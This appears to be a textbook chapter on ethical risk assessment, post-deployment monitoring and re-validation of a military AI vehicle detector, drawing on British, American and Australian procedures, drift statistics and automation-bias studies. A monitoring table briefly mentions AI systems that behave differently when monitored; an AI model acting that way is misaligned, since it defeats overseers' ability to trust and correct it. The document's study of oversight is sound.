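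A project can therefore go to ministers on ethical grounds even if it costs too little to reach them otherwise. The Ministry also gives special attention to AI used for kinetic effects (the use of physical force) and AI in novel or contentious roles. When the top of the department needs to own the ethical risk, the team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the policy, and notify the Defence AI Centre.

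The level of approval depends on residual risk, which the Ministry defines as the risk that remains if the planned controls are in place and working as intended. The detector's main control is the analyst. If analysts dismiss nearly every false box, the residual risk is low, but an analyst watching several screens at the end of a night shift may dismiss far fewer. If the team overestimates how many false boxes analysts dismiss, it will underestimate the risk, and the lower rating will send the decision to a less senior official. The team should therefore test its assumption in the analyst trial before using it to lower the rating.

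The published directive doesn't contain the criteria for scoring impact and likelihood. The Ministry left them to a second volume of guidance, which was still in preparation in November 2024, and issued preliminary versions internally. Readers therefore can't work out from the directive alone what rating the detector should receive.

Even after approval, the team must safely halt development or deployment if significant negative effects are imminent, severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk, and may resume only once it can manage the risk. If a fielded system behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, operators must stop using it until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. For the detector, a safe halt might mean returning to the previous version between missions, because removing every box from the screen during a flight could itself be dangerous.

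The assessment also has to appear in the project's plans. The Ministry requires these to include steps throughout development and use that allow the team to meet the ethical principles. It recommends that the plans be version-controlled and cover monitoring, controlled release, handover between phases, environmental effects and how people agree changes or exceptions to an approved plan. The detector's plan could state, before anyone trains a model, which kinds of error will block a release and who may allow an exception. Otherwise, the developers would have to set the limits after seeing the scores, when they already have a version they want to release.

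### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a voluntary tool that helps teams conduct such an assessment themselves. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), which announced the tool, presents it as a key product of the 2022 Responsible AI strategy. CDAO now also calls it the "Reliable" AI Toolkit and still describes it as a minimum viable product, an early version that it intends to improve.

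Its central process, SHIELD, is named after six activities that CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists in order: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. To "hone operationalizations", the team turns general aims into requirements and finds ways to measure whether it has met them.

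Teams record their findings in Statements of Concern, which can be as short as one or two sentences. A statement for the detector might read: "The model may mark civilian buses as military vehicles because the training footage contains few buses." The team estimates the concern's impact and likelihood, prioritizes it, proposes ways to reduce the risk and decides how to tell whether they work. It then updates the statement throughout the system's life. A statement may also describe an opportunity, such as using the detector to warn analysts about ambulances.

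Several of the Toolkit's questions apply directly to the detector. CDAO asks whether it would be better to reduce one type of error than another, how errors affect different groups of people, and whether AI achieves anything another tool could not. At an earlier stage, CDAO asks teams to consider uses the system was not designed for, indirect effects on society, and burdens on users, including moral injury, the lasting distress people may feel after taking part in something they believe was wrong.

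For deployment, CDAO asks whether users can report concerns, what protection whistleblowers have, and whether people harmed by the system can seek redress. Redress will be hard to provide in a war because bus passengers, for example, are unlikely ever to learn that a detector marked their bus.

The Toolkit sorts questions by role, showing who is responsible or accountable and who should only be consulted or informed, so the programme manager doesn't have to answer everything. Teams can also save time by hiding questions that don't apply to them, but a team that describes its detector as an "analysis tool" could hide questions about weapons that it should answer.

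The Toolkit gives more detail than the British directive about what to ask. The British procedure carries more authority because its rating determines who must approve the risk, whereas completing the Toolkit's voluntary self-assessment gives nobody the power to stop a release. Answers to the Toolkit's questions could supply the evidence for a rating like Britain's.

### The Australian method and Athena AI

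Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published its own method in 2021, after a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations. The method groups ethical questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) explains that the method is not official government policy. Devitt also helped write the method.

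It has three tools. The first is a checklist that requires the team to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, and how the system will work with human operators without inviting misuse. The team must also explain which frameworks it will use, bring in subject experts, and choose suitable verification and validation techniques.

The second tool is a risk matrix in the form of a working table. For each activity, the team records the ethical topic, the risk of leaving it unaddressed, the planned actions, the timeline, the expected outcome, the person responsible and the current status. The risk field covers risk to the *project's objectives*, which is not the same as risk to people outside the project. If the detector marks more buses as military, the project might still meet all its written objectives, so the team should record the danger to passengers separately.

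The third tool, for larger programmes, is a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan. A contractor must write one when the assessed ethical risk exceeds a set threshold. Before deciding whether to buy the system, defence officials can see how the contractor intends to reduce legal and ethical risks.

The most detailed account of the method in use concerns Athena AI, which helps military operators identify people and objects they are not allowed to attack. It alerts the operator when it detects non-combatants, signs of surrender or injury, or protected symbols such as those on medical facilities. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system's developers dealt with the ethical questions. Bornstein worked for the company that makes Athena AI.

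The team began with scenarios that a former military legal officer had written about difficult decisions made with limited intelligence. Ethicists, lawyers and human-factors specialists then discussed how AI might support the law of war and the rules of engagement, and what this would look like in code. Their workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the model's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons-review experts.

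The developers also used a list of questions called the Data Ethics Canvas, such as what would happen if the system mislabelled something. They transferred the risks they found to the matrix, where each has an action, a deadline and a responsible person. At every project milestone they check whether they have reduced each risk, removed it through a design choice or still need to monitor it. They can also trace each model to its training data, its settings, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to meet.

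The case is useful evidence that a small company can do this work. It doesn't show that the work made targeting safer, because Roberson and colleagues give no error rates and leave a thorough test of the design for later. Error rates matter because an operator who gets used to Athena's warnings may take the absence of a warning as permission to fire, so a civilian the system fails to detect could be in more danger than without it.

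### From concept to withdrawal

The next table shows how a team could spread one assessment over the detector's life. It combines the British procedure with questions from the American and Australian tools. The decision-makers are partly illustrative, because the Ministry of Defence lets each organisation assign its own roles. "Risk owner" means the person who is accountable for a particular risk.

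| Stage | Question | Record | Who decides | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whom could a wrong box harm, and is AI needed? | First ethical risk assessment and the reasons for choosing AI | The official at the level that the risk rating requires | No adequate way to reduce the risk, or a safer method that does the job |
| Data | Do the labels distinguish buses, ambulances and tractors from military vehicles? | Data card, with known gaps | Risk owner, advised by image analysts | Too little footage of a vehicle that civilians depend on |
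| Training | Which errors matter most? | Reasons for the chosen measures and settings | Lead engineer, within limits that the risk owner has approved | A better average score that requires breaking one of those limits |
| Testing | How do errors fall on different groups? | Results for each group and updated Statements of Concern | Risk owner, using the independent testers' results | A broken limit, or a group too small to judge |
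| Release | Is the residual risk acceptable for this use? | Signed decision, with any conditions | The official at the level that the updated rating requires | No approval, an untested control, or no way to restore the old version |
| Operation | Is the system causing harm, or has its use changed? | Incident reports and revised assessment | Commander for an immediate halt, approving official for a return to use | Unacceptable behaviour, or use outside the approved scope |
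| Withdrawal | Could removing the system, or reusing its data, cause harm? | Retirement plan | The senior leader responsible for the system | No safe substitute for users, or an unapproved plan to reuse the model or data |

The last row covers retirement. CDAO asks teams to set the conditions for it in advance and to make sure that nobody reuses the hardware, software or data in harmful ways. For example, the detector's footage may show where a village's residents drive each morning, and that information would still be sensitive after the detector was retired.

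A pipeline can enforce some of these entries by blocking the build of any release that lacks a data card, an approved rating or a signature, but it can't verify that the person who signed understood the risk.

### Fewer errors overall, but more marked buses

The difference between what a gate can detect and what a person must decide is clearest when a new version performs better on average but worse for one group. Suppose the developers retrain the detector in May and test the April and May versions on the same 10,000 images, 400 of which show civilian buses. For simplicity, each image allows only one error, and the only possible error on a bus is marking it as military.

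| | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) |
| Civilian buses marked as military | 8 of 400 (2%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Errors on all other images | 992 of 9,600 (10.3%) | 780 of 9,600 (8.1%) |

A gate that checks only the total would release May's version, which makes 20% fewer errors, but a gate with a separate limit of, say, 3% for buses would block it. The pipeline could also check whether the increase in bus errors might be due to chance. The evidence for a real increase is weakest if May's version corrected all eight of April's mistakes and made 20 new ones. Even then, if retraining had made no difference to buses, chance would produce a gap this large less than 4% of the time. As with the recall test, this assumes that the images are independent.

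The automatic check depends on decisions that people made earlier. Someone had to choose the limit, collect 400 images of buses and ask the labellers to separate buses from other civilian vehicles. If the labellers had used only "civilian vehicle", the 12 additional errors might have gone unnoticed in a category that improved overall. The check also can't detect a problem with school minibuses if nobody thought to label them separately.

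Once the gate has stopped the release, someone has to compare different kinds of harm. May's version makes 212 fewer errors on other images and 12 more on buses. If marking a bus is *w* times as bad as an average error of the other kinds, the new version does less harm in this test only when

12*w* < 212, so *w* < 17.7.

An official who thinks marking a bus is 20 times as bad should reject the new version, while one who thinks it is 10 times as bad should prefer it. The pipeline can do the division, but it can't determine *w*, which also varies with the setting. A wrong box on a map used to study traffic has little effect, but if an analyst passes one to an artillery unit, everyone on the bus might be killed.

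The answer also depends on where the detector flies. Buses make up 4% of the test images, but suppose they make up 20% in one town. If the error rates stay the same, May's version will make 6 more errors on buses and about 18 fewer other errors in every 1,000 images. The break-even value of *w* then falls to about 3. An official could reasonably approve the new version for open farmland and refuse it for the town.

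The official needs to examine the 212 errors that disappeared just as closely. If most were missed anti-aircraft launchers, keeping April's version would endanger aircrews. If most were false boxes on tractors, the new version would protect farmers but expose bus passengers to more risk. A single value of *w* doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the official needs to see the errors by type before choosing *w*.

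The team may have a better option than accepting or rejecting May's version as it stands. It could collect more footage of buses and retrain, or require a second analyst to check every box on a long vehicle. If the team relies on the second analyst to lower the residual risk, it has to test whether that check catches the mistakes. The team should also update the ethical risk assessment because the change in outputs affects who is at risk, even though the detector's purpose hasn't changed.

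### Checklists, risk matrices and late assessments

The worry that a checklist will replace judgement has some basis. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, presents slides in which the stated purpose of frameworks and checklists is to help users build "muscle memory" for assessing risks. Habit helps a team remember to ask a question, but it could also lead a tired team to repeat an earlier answer without reassessing the risk. Some questions in the American Toolkit make this easier because "yes" is a complete answer to them, such as whether the team has conducted a data ethics review.

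Other questions, such as "which type of error should we reduce?", are much harder to answer by habit, because the team has to think about who would suffer from each type. A written list also stops the team from forgetting a question when an experienced colleague leaves. So the list is worth having, but the questions should require an explanation and each answer should be able to change the decision. A team that has answered every question for a year without altering a design or delaying a release should ask whether it is still making judgements. None of the published accounts of these tools compares teams that used them with teams that didn't, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

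Risk matrices can also make a guess look like a measurement. Even the 5% error rate for buses has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. Suppose analysts dismiss between 90% and 99% of the wrong boxes, and nobody has measured the figure more closely. Then anywhere from one in 3,000 to one in 130 buses could pass both the detector and the analyst as military vehicles. The risk of an actual attack is even more uncertain. A team could use these figures to defend two or three different likelihood ratings, and the choice might decide whether a minister or a local manager has to give approval.

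The matrix is still useful for deciding who should look at the problem, which takes less precision than deciding whether to release the model. When the evidence spans two ratings, it is sensible to use the higher one and give the official both the range and the label. CDAO asks teams to identify the limits of their measurements and consider whether those limits require them to revisit their risk calculations. The official should also see how much the rating depends on the analysts, so that one untested assumption can't move the decision to a lower level of authority unnoticed.

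Another complaint is that assessment just before release comes too late, because by then the team has chosen its data, spent its budget and promised a delivery date. Roberson and colleagues report this problem in legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. These reviews typically happen late in procurement, when designers have little opportunity to respond. If the detector's training footage contains hardly any buses, a reviewer at the release stage can reject the model but can't supply the missing footage.

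This is a good argument for starting earlier, as the British procedure requires and the Athena team did. The later check is still needed, because nobody could have known in January that retraining in May would raise the number of marked buses from 8 to 20. The early assessment makes sure that the team labels buses and sets a limit, and the later one shows whether a particular version has exceeded it. Repeating the work adds to the burden on companies, and Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that responsible-innovation methods can take a lot of time and money. For routine releases, the team could reduce this burden by repeating only the automatic checks and reopening the full assessment when one of them fails or the use changes.

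### The scenario study of the Software Acquisition Pathway

Starting early depends on whether the rules for buying software tell teams to do so. The Pentagon's main route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, has a planning phase followed by an execution phase in which teams repeatedly develop and release software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines whether the pathway's rules and guidance give programme offices enough direction to plan for AI.

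The method was Policy Scenario Analysis, in which researchers follow an invented case through existing rules to find gaps in the instructions. The main case was a system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and that had to run near the front line with unreliable communications. The comparison case was a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. If the guidance was adequate for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the weakness probably came from the special demands of AI and not from the pathway in general.

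Lugo and Davis examined five planning problems in both programs: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight. They judged whether the guidance on each problem was explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting system, they rated the guidance on testing as explicit and the guidance on the other four as partial.

They found plenty of policy on human oversight. The Pentagon's ethical principles, the 2021 memorandum and the 2022 strategy all cover matters such as accountability, limits on use and the ability to switch a system off. But the pathway doesn't require a team to document how people will supervise the AI, and it has no standard criterion for judging the explanation. The core instruction also has no fixed check, before the execution phase begins, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. The flight planner doesn't have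 the same problem, because a mission planner can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI programmes, whose planning documents and reviews must cover human oversight. The British requirement to put ethical steps in every project's plans is a simpler version of the same idea. The American Toolkit also covers part of the gap, since CDAO asks teams whether they have a procedure for deciding when the system's actions need human approval. A team that answers carefully will have much of the missing explanation, but the pathway doesn't require anyone to read it before development starts.

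The study shows what the rules allow, which may differ from what programme offices do. One researcher made all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The study covers only the policy documents available in November 2025. Lugo and Davis didn't examine a real programme or follow their invented ones beyond planning. A careful office could write its own oversight plan and review it before development begins. But under the rules as Lugo and Davis read them, a less careful office could start building a targeting system with an approved test strategy but no agreed account of how its operator would override it.

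## Monitoring a model after it is fielded

An official who approves the vehicle detector relies on tests and trials done before its release. Once the drones are in service, the season, the enemy and the analysts' habits change, so the official's risk estimate can become wrong even if nobody alters the software. Monitoring means collecting evidence during service to check whether the reasons for the approval still hold.

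### Four things to monitor

The detector's team can monitor the health of the software, the inputs, the correctness of the outputs, and how analysts use them.

Software health is the easiest thing to monitor. A program can record whether the detector is running, how many frames it processes each second, and whether the model's digital fingerprint matches the approved version. These checks give immediate results, but a detector can pass all of them while mistaking tractors for military vehicles.

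The inputs are the images that reach the model. Software can measure their brightness, sharpness and altitude and compare them with the training footage without knowing what the images show. Monitoring correctness requires someone to establish what was really inside each box. This "ground truth" is often expensive or impossible to obtain.

Monitoring use means recording how long analysts look at each box, how often they dismiss one, and whether a unit has started using the boxes for a purpose nobody approved, such as directing artillery. Some of this never appears in an automatic log, which is one reason Kapusta and colleagues also want teams to collect feedback from operators.

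### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work more finely. Its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops, whose attendees included Pentagon staff, and a review of 87 papers. It sorts the results into six categories. The table applies each category to the detector, with invented examples.

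| Category | Question | Example for the detector | Obstacles that Rao and colleagues document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Precision on recent footage | Missing ground truth, undetected drift, no agreed baselines or alarm thresholds |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across all the equipment? | Frames lost between the aircraft and the display | Logs scattered across many machines |
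| Human factors | Does the system serve its users well, and can they understand it? | Share of boxes that analysts dismiss | Little research on how people and AI change each other's behaviour, and the burden of collecting feedback |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Signs that someone has altered the model | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply to it? | Use outside the approved scope | Complex and changing policies |
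| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Harm to civilians across a whole district | Incident reports that miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Workshop participants described obstacles that affect every category, including a lack of trusted standards, a shortage of qualified staff and high costs. They also said that useful measures differ so much between applications that common tools are hard to build. One participant asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped" environment, which has no connection to outside networks. Many military systems run in such environments, but the report does not answer the question.

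Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected them. Their report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often each difficulty causes a failure. It is mainly about generative AI, but the missing ground truth and scattered logs are at least as serious for a detector on an aircraft.

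### Two kinds of drift

Let *x* be an image and *y* the correct answer for it, such as "military" or "civilian". The probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular answer is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*).

The first term describes how often each kind of image appears, and the second describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given image. Drift can affect either.

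As the days get shorter, more of the footage comes from dusk, which changes P(*x*), the distribution of the detector's inputs. The definition of a tank stays the same, but more of the tanks in the footage are poorly lit. Engineers often call this data drift.

Concept drift is a change in P(*y* given *x*), which means that the correct answer for the same image changes. Suppose that in April every green lorry of a certain type belongs to the enemy. In May the enemy retreats, leaving hundreds of these lorries behind, and farmers start driving them. The lorries look the same from the air, but "military" is now often the wrong answer.

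A monitor's ability to detect drift depends on the data it uses. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, divides methods for detecting concept drift into two groups. Error-based methods measure falls in performance directly but need ground truth. Distribution-based methods compare data without ground truth, but they may flag harmless shifts. They can also miss harmful changes. If farmers start driving the lorries that soldiers used to drive, the distribution of images, P(*x*), stays the same, so no method that uses only the images can detect the change.

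### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a common distribution-based measure that banks use to check whether their borrowers have changed. An engineer sorts the data into groups and compares each group's share in a reference period, *r*, with its share now, *s*:

PSI = the sum over all groups of (*s* − *r*) × ln(*s*/*r*)

Suppose the team sorts the detector's boxes by the light in which the camera filmed them.

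| Light | Reference share | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Cloud | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a rule of thumb in which a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change. The team's monitor would therefore sound an alarm at a PSI of 0.30.

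The alarm doesn't show whether the detector has got worse, because the PSI would be 0.30 whether or not overall precision had fallen. If the detector's precision is 90% in every kind of light, its overall precision is still 90% and the alarm is unnecessary. But if its precision is 93% in sun and cloud and 63% at dusk, its overall precision has fallen from 90% to 84%.

The opposite happens with the abandoned lorries. Suppose the detector draws 1,000 boxes, of which 900 are right, including 100 around green lorries. Farmers then take over 50 of the lorries, so 50 boxes become wrong and precision falls from 90% to 85%. The light hasn't changed, so the PSI is zero. Sorting the boxes by vehicle type wouldn't reveal the drop either, because the detector still draws 100 boxes around green lorries.

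The PSI is also unreliable with small samples. The rule of thumb ignores sample size, and if a group appears in one period but not the other, as with the first snow of winter, the formula gives infinity. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of sample size by simulating 30 days of monitoring. Each day's batch came from the same census data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 29 days with batches of 100. With batches of 200, the average fell to 1.6 days.

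Another method in the experiment, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size and detected the largest artificial shift on up to 90% of the days when that shift was present. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, also had very few false alarms but almost never detected a real shift. A monitor that rarely sounds an alarm may therefore just be insensitive.

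Singh also claims that a standard correction for repeated testing substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it. The study is a single researcher's preprint using one civilian dataset, so its exact numbers won't transfer to drone video. Drone units will still face the underlying problem, because small samples vary by chance and a unit may obtain only 50 usable images a day, many of them nearly identical.

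*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data harms the model. D3M trains a model whose last layer yields many slightly different versions of its answers. On many batches of familiar data, engineers measure how often each version disagrees with the main model and record the highest rate in each batch to learn what is normal. In service, the monitor calculates the same figure for new, unlabelled images and sounds an alarm if it is unusually high. For example, the highest disagreement rate might stay below 8% in 95 of every 100 familiar batches but reach 15% in tonight's footage.

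Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on photographs, tissue slides and hospital records. They report that it detected harmful shifts about as well as competing methods and raised few false alarms over harmless ones. Their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. The method sorts whole inputs into classes, so engineers would have to adapt it for a detector that draws boxes around objects. It wouldn't detect the change in the lorries' ownership, because all the versions would still classify the lorries as military.

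### How long it takes to notice a fall in precision

To detect that kind of change, somebody has to check the boxes. Suppose a later version of the detector starts with a precision of 90%, an improvement on the 75% in the first test, and the team wants to know if it falls to 85%. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. In a one-sided test, those choices correspond to the standard values 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of boxes to check is approximately

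*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252.

If the unit can check whether five boxes a day are correct, the test takes about 50 days. In that time, a detector that draws 200 boxes a day would produce about 500 additional wrong boxes. Monthly retraining would also replace the version being tested before the test was finished, and the 150 checks possible in a month would detect the fall only about 60% of the time.

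Larger falls can be detected sooner. A fall to 80% takes about 70 checks to detect, or two weeks, and a fall to 70% takes about 20 checks, or four days. The team could also detect the fall to 85% with only about 120 checks if it accepted false alarms in one out of five tests of a detector that hadn't changed.

The calculation assumes that the team chooses boxes at random and tests once, after collecting all the results. Analysts are more likely to confirm a tank in an open field than a shape under trees, and a sample of easy cases would make precision look too high. If the team checks the running total every day and raises an alarm the first time it crosses the threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises well above 5%.

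### What makes military monitoring harder

A civilian company could often solve this problem by checking more cases, but in war some of the evidence doesn't reach the team and some no longer exists.

The first obstacle to monitoring is communications. Distance or jamming can cut a drone's radio link, and its footage may then be missing from the central log. The detector can save images, bounding boxes and confidence scores on board for the team to collect after landing, but this uses storage and power and delays the results by hours or days. If the enemy shoots the drone down, the team loses the log and the enemy may capture it. The surviving logs could also be misleading, since the lost drones may have flown over the best-hidden air defences.

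Classification prevents units from combining their footage, but they could share totals, such as the number of boxes they checked and the number that were wrong. Five units each checking five boxes a day would together have 250 results in ten days, instead of the 50 that one unit would have alone. But totals can reveal where a unit is active, and a combined figure can hide a local failure. If precision falls to 65% in one unit and stays at 90% in the other four, the combined figure is 85%, which looks like a small drop in every unit. Classification can also prevent a monitor on the aircraft from comparing new images with the training footage. D3M is useful in that case because it needs no training data in service.

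A strike can destroy the evidence that would show whether it was justified. If an analyst reports a vehicle and artillery hits it, the wreck may not show whether it was a supply truck or a farmer's truck. The team can preserve the video from before each strike and have experts review a random sample without telling them what the detector or the analyst concluded. This review takes scarce experts away from current operations, and it can't correct every error because a convincing decoy may fool the experts too.

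Missed vehicles are harder to count than wrong boxes because nobody has a list of them. If one in 200 frames without a box contains a missed vehicle, an expert must examine 2,000 frames to find about ten. At 30 seconds a frame, that takes almost 17 hours. A unit can also plant test cases, by parking its own vehicles at known positions or inserting recorded clips into the video, and count how many the detector finds. Parking vehicles uses fuel and crews. Inserted clips could lead an analyst to report a vehicle that isn't there, so somebody has to remove the clips' results before they reach a commander. Both methods test only the kinds of concealment that the team has thought of.

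An enemy who wants the detector to fail will look for others. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that irregular tactics are by definition hard to anticipate in training data. The enemy could also deceive the monitor with the inflatable tanks mentioned earlier, or with smoke that sets off an alarm when the detector still works. A thermal camera is a partial check, because a recently driven tank has a warm engine and a decoy usually doesn't. But the camera adds weight and expense, and the enemy may put heaters in the decoys in response.

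### Over-reliance by operators

The easiest source of ground truth is the analysts' own work. The team can count how many boxes the analysts dismiss as wrong and how many they accept as right. This works only if the analysts judge independently of the detector.

Suppose that in April ten of every 100 boxes the detector draws are wrong and the analysts dismiss all ten, so the log correctly shows 90% precision. In May, 15 are wrong, but the analysts have come to trust the detector and again dismiss only ten. The log still shows 90%, although precision has fallen to 85%. Collecting more results wouldn't help, because the mistakes are in the labels. Too little trust can make precision look worse than it is. If the analysts in April had dismissed five good boxes along with the ten bad ones, the log would have shown 85% and might have set off an alarm.

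Researchers call excessive trust "automation bias" and unjustified distrust "algorithm aversion". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, measured both in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and told them it came from either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

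In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. These are percentages of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. For trials with wrong advice alone, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups estimates the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

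The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is accurate. But a detector's approval can become outdated, and analysts who still think the detector is thoroughly tested may then trust it too much.

A larger experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system, also found distrust. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less of it when the system explained its output, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published what appears to be the researchers' own account of the study. According to this account, participants were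 more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The account reports no evidence of automation bias and notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results are a good reason not to assume that soldiers accept whatever a computer shows them, but they are weaker evidence about how analysts will use the detector. Kahn and colleagues asked participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, whereas an analyst sees the box and the vehicle together. Each participant also made only ten decisions, while an analyst may see hundreds of boxes in a night. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Improving the detector could therefore make analysts worse at noticing its remaining errors.

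The West Point experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. An analyst who stops searching the parts of the screen without boxes makes this error, and the log doesn't record the vehicles they miss.

Civilian evidence gives more reason for concern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped them considerably when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. Participants who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. The researchers didn't find this pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

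The detector's team can apply that result by giving analysts a random sample of recorded frames without boxes and asking them to mark the vehicles themselves. Comparing their marks with the detector's boxes would give a fairer estimate of precision and reveal some of the missed vehicles, though the marking would take up analysts' time.

### What an alarm should trigger

Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly. Kapusta and colleagues don't say when a team should restrict a system, return to an older version or withdraw it. The detector's team therefore has to set its own rules, preferably before the first alarm, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the system running.

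Restricting the detector's use is a sensible first response when its inputs have drifted but nobody knows whether its outputs have got worse. If the share of dusk footage has tripled, the unit could require a second analyst to check every box drawn on dusk footage, or hide those boxes, while experts label a sample. The detector would stay in use by day. Restriction also makes sense after a single grave error, such as a box around an ambulance that an analyst passed on as a military vehicle, and the unit should not wait for 250 checks before imposing it.

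Returning to an older version helps only if the fault came with the new one. The team can check this by running April's and May's versions on the same recently checked footage. If April's still has 90% precision and May's has 80%, the team should restore April's. If both have 80%, conditions have probably changed, as they did when farmers took over the lorries, and restoring April's would not help. Going back also requires the team to keep the old model together with its software and settings, confirm that they still run on the aircraft, and remind analysts of the old version's weaknesses.

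Withdrawing the model is appropriate when someone may have tampered with it and the team has no trustworthy copy, or when no version stays within the approved limits even with restrictions. Withdrawal also has risks, because analysts then have to search the video unaided. A unit that expects to cope without the detector should practise doing so.

An alarm shouldn't trigger automatic withdrawal of the detector unless there is clear evidence of tampering. If a high PSI were enough to switch the detector off, the enemy could disable it by lighting smoke fires. A person should first check whether the camera is faulty, whether other sensors agree and how much the unit depends on the detector that day. Whoever imposes a restriction should record what evidence would justify lifting it. For the dusk footage, that might be at least 90% precision on a fresh sample of checked boxes or, if the developers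 have to retrain the model, a new version that has passed its tests.

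## When a changed model or a changed setting needs re-validation

If the developers retrain the detector to work at dusk, they produce a model that no official has approved. The unit wants it quickly, and most of the evidence for the old version seems likely to still apply. Re-validation means validating a system again because the model, its setting or its use has changed. Repeating all the original work after every change would make monthly releases impossible, but skipping re-validation would mean flying the new model under the old one's approval. The team therefore has to decide which changes end an approval and how much evidence to collect again when one does.

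### Changes to the model, the setting and what people know

An approval covers a particular model when used by specific people, for a specific purpose and in specific conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI that controls physical machines, takes the same view of robots. Nobody should assume that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change, and changes in calibration, communications, human behaviour or the task can matter as much as changes in software. The table applies this to the detector.

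| Change | Example | Evidence that may no longer hold | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parameters (also called weights) | Monthly retraining | Every test of what the model recognises | Run both versions on the same footage |
| New data | A different company labels the footage | The claim that labels are accurate and consistent | Have the new company relabel a sample of old footage |
| New decision threshold | The display shows less certain boxes | Recall, precision and the analysts' workload | Recalculate the scores, then hold a short analyst trial |
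| New sensor | A camera with a different lens | Every test on the old camera's footage | Film the same vehicles with both cameras |
| New terrain or enemy behaviour | Snow, or a new type of net | The claim that test footage resembles the battlefield | Collect and label new footage |
| New mission | The boxes direct artillery | The risk rating and the required precision | Repeat the whole assessment |
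| New users | Reservists replace experienced analysts | The assumed rate at which analysts dismiss wrong boxes | Repeat the analyst trial |

A team can easily overlook a change to the confidence threshold. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the display shows only boxes that score above the threshold. Suppose a unit lowers the threshold from 50% to 30% to miss fewer vehicles. On the original test footage of 100 vehicles, recall might rise from 90% to 94% while precision falls from 75% to 60%, which would raise the number of false boxes from 30 to about 63. The model's digital fingerprint would still match the approved version because its parameters are the same. The team can work out the new scores from stored results in minutes, but it needs a trial to find out whether analysts can cope with twice as many false boxes.

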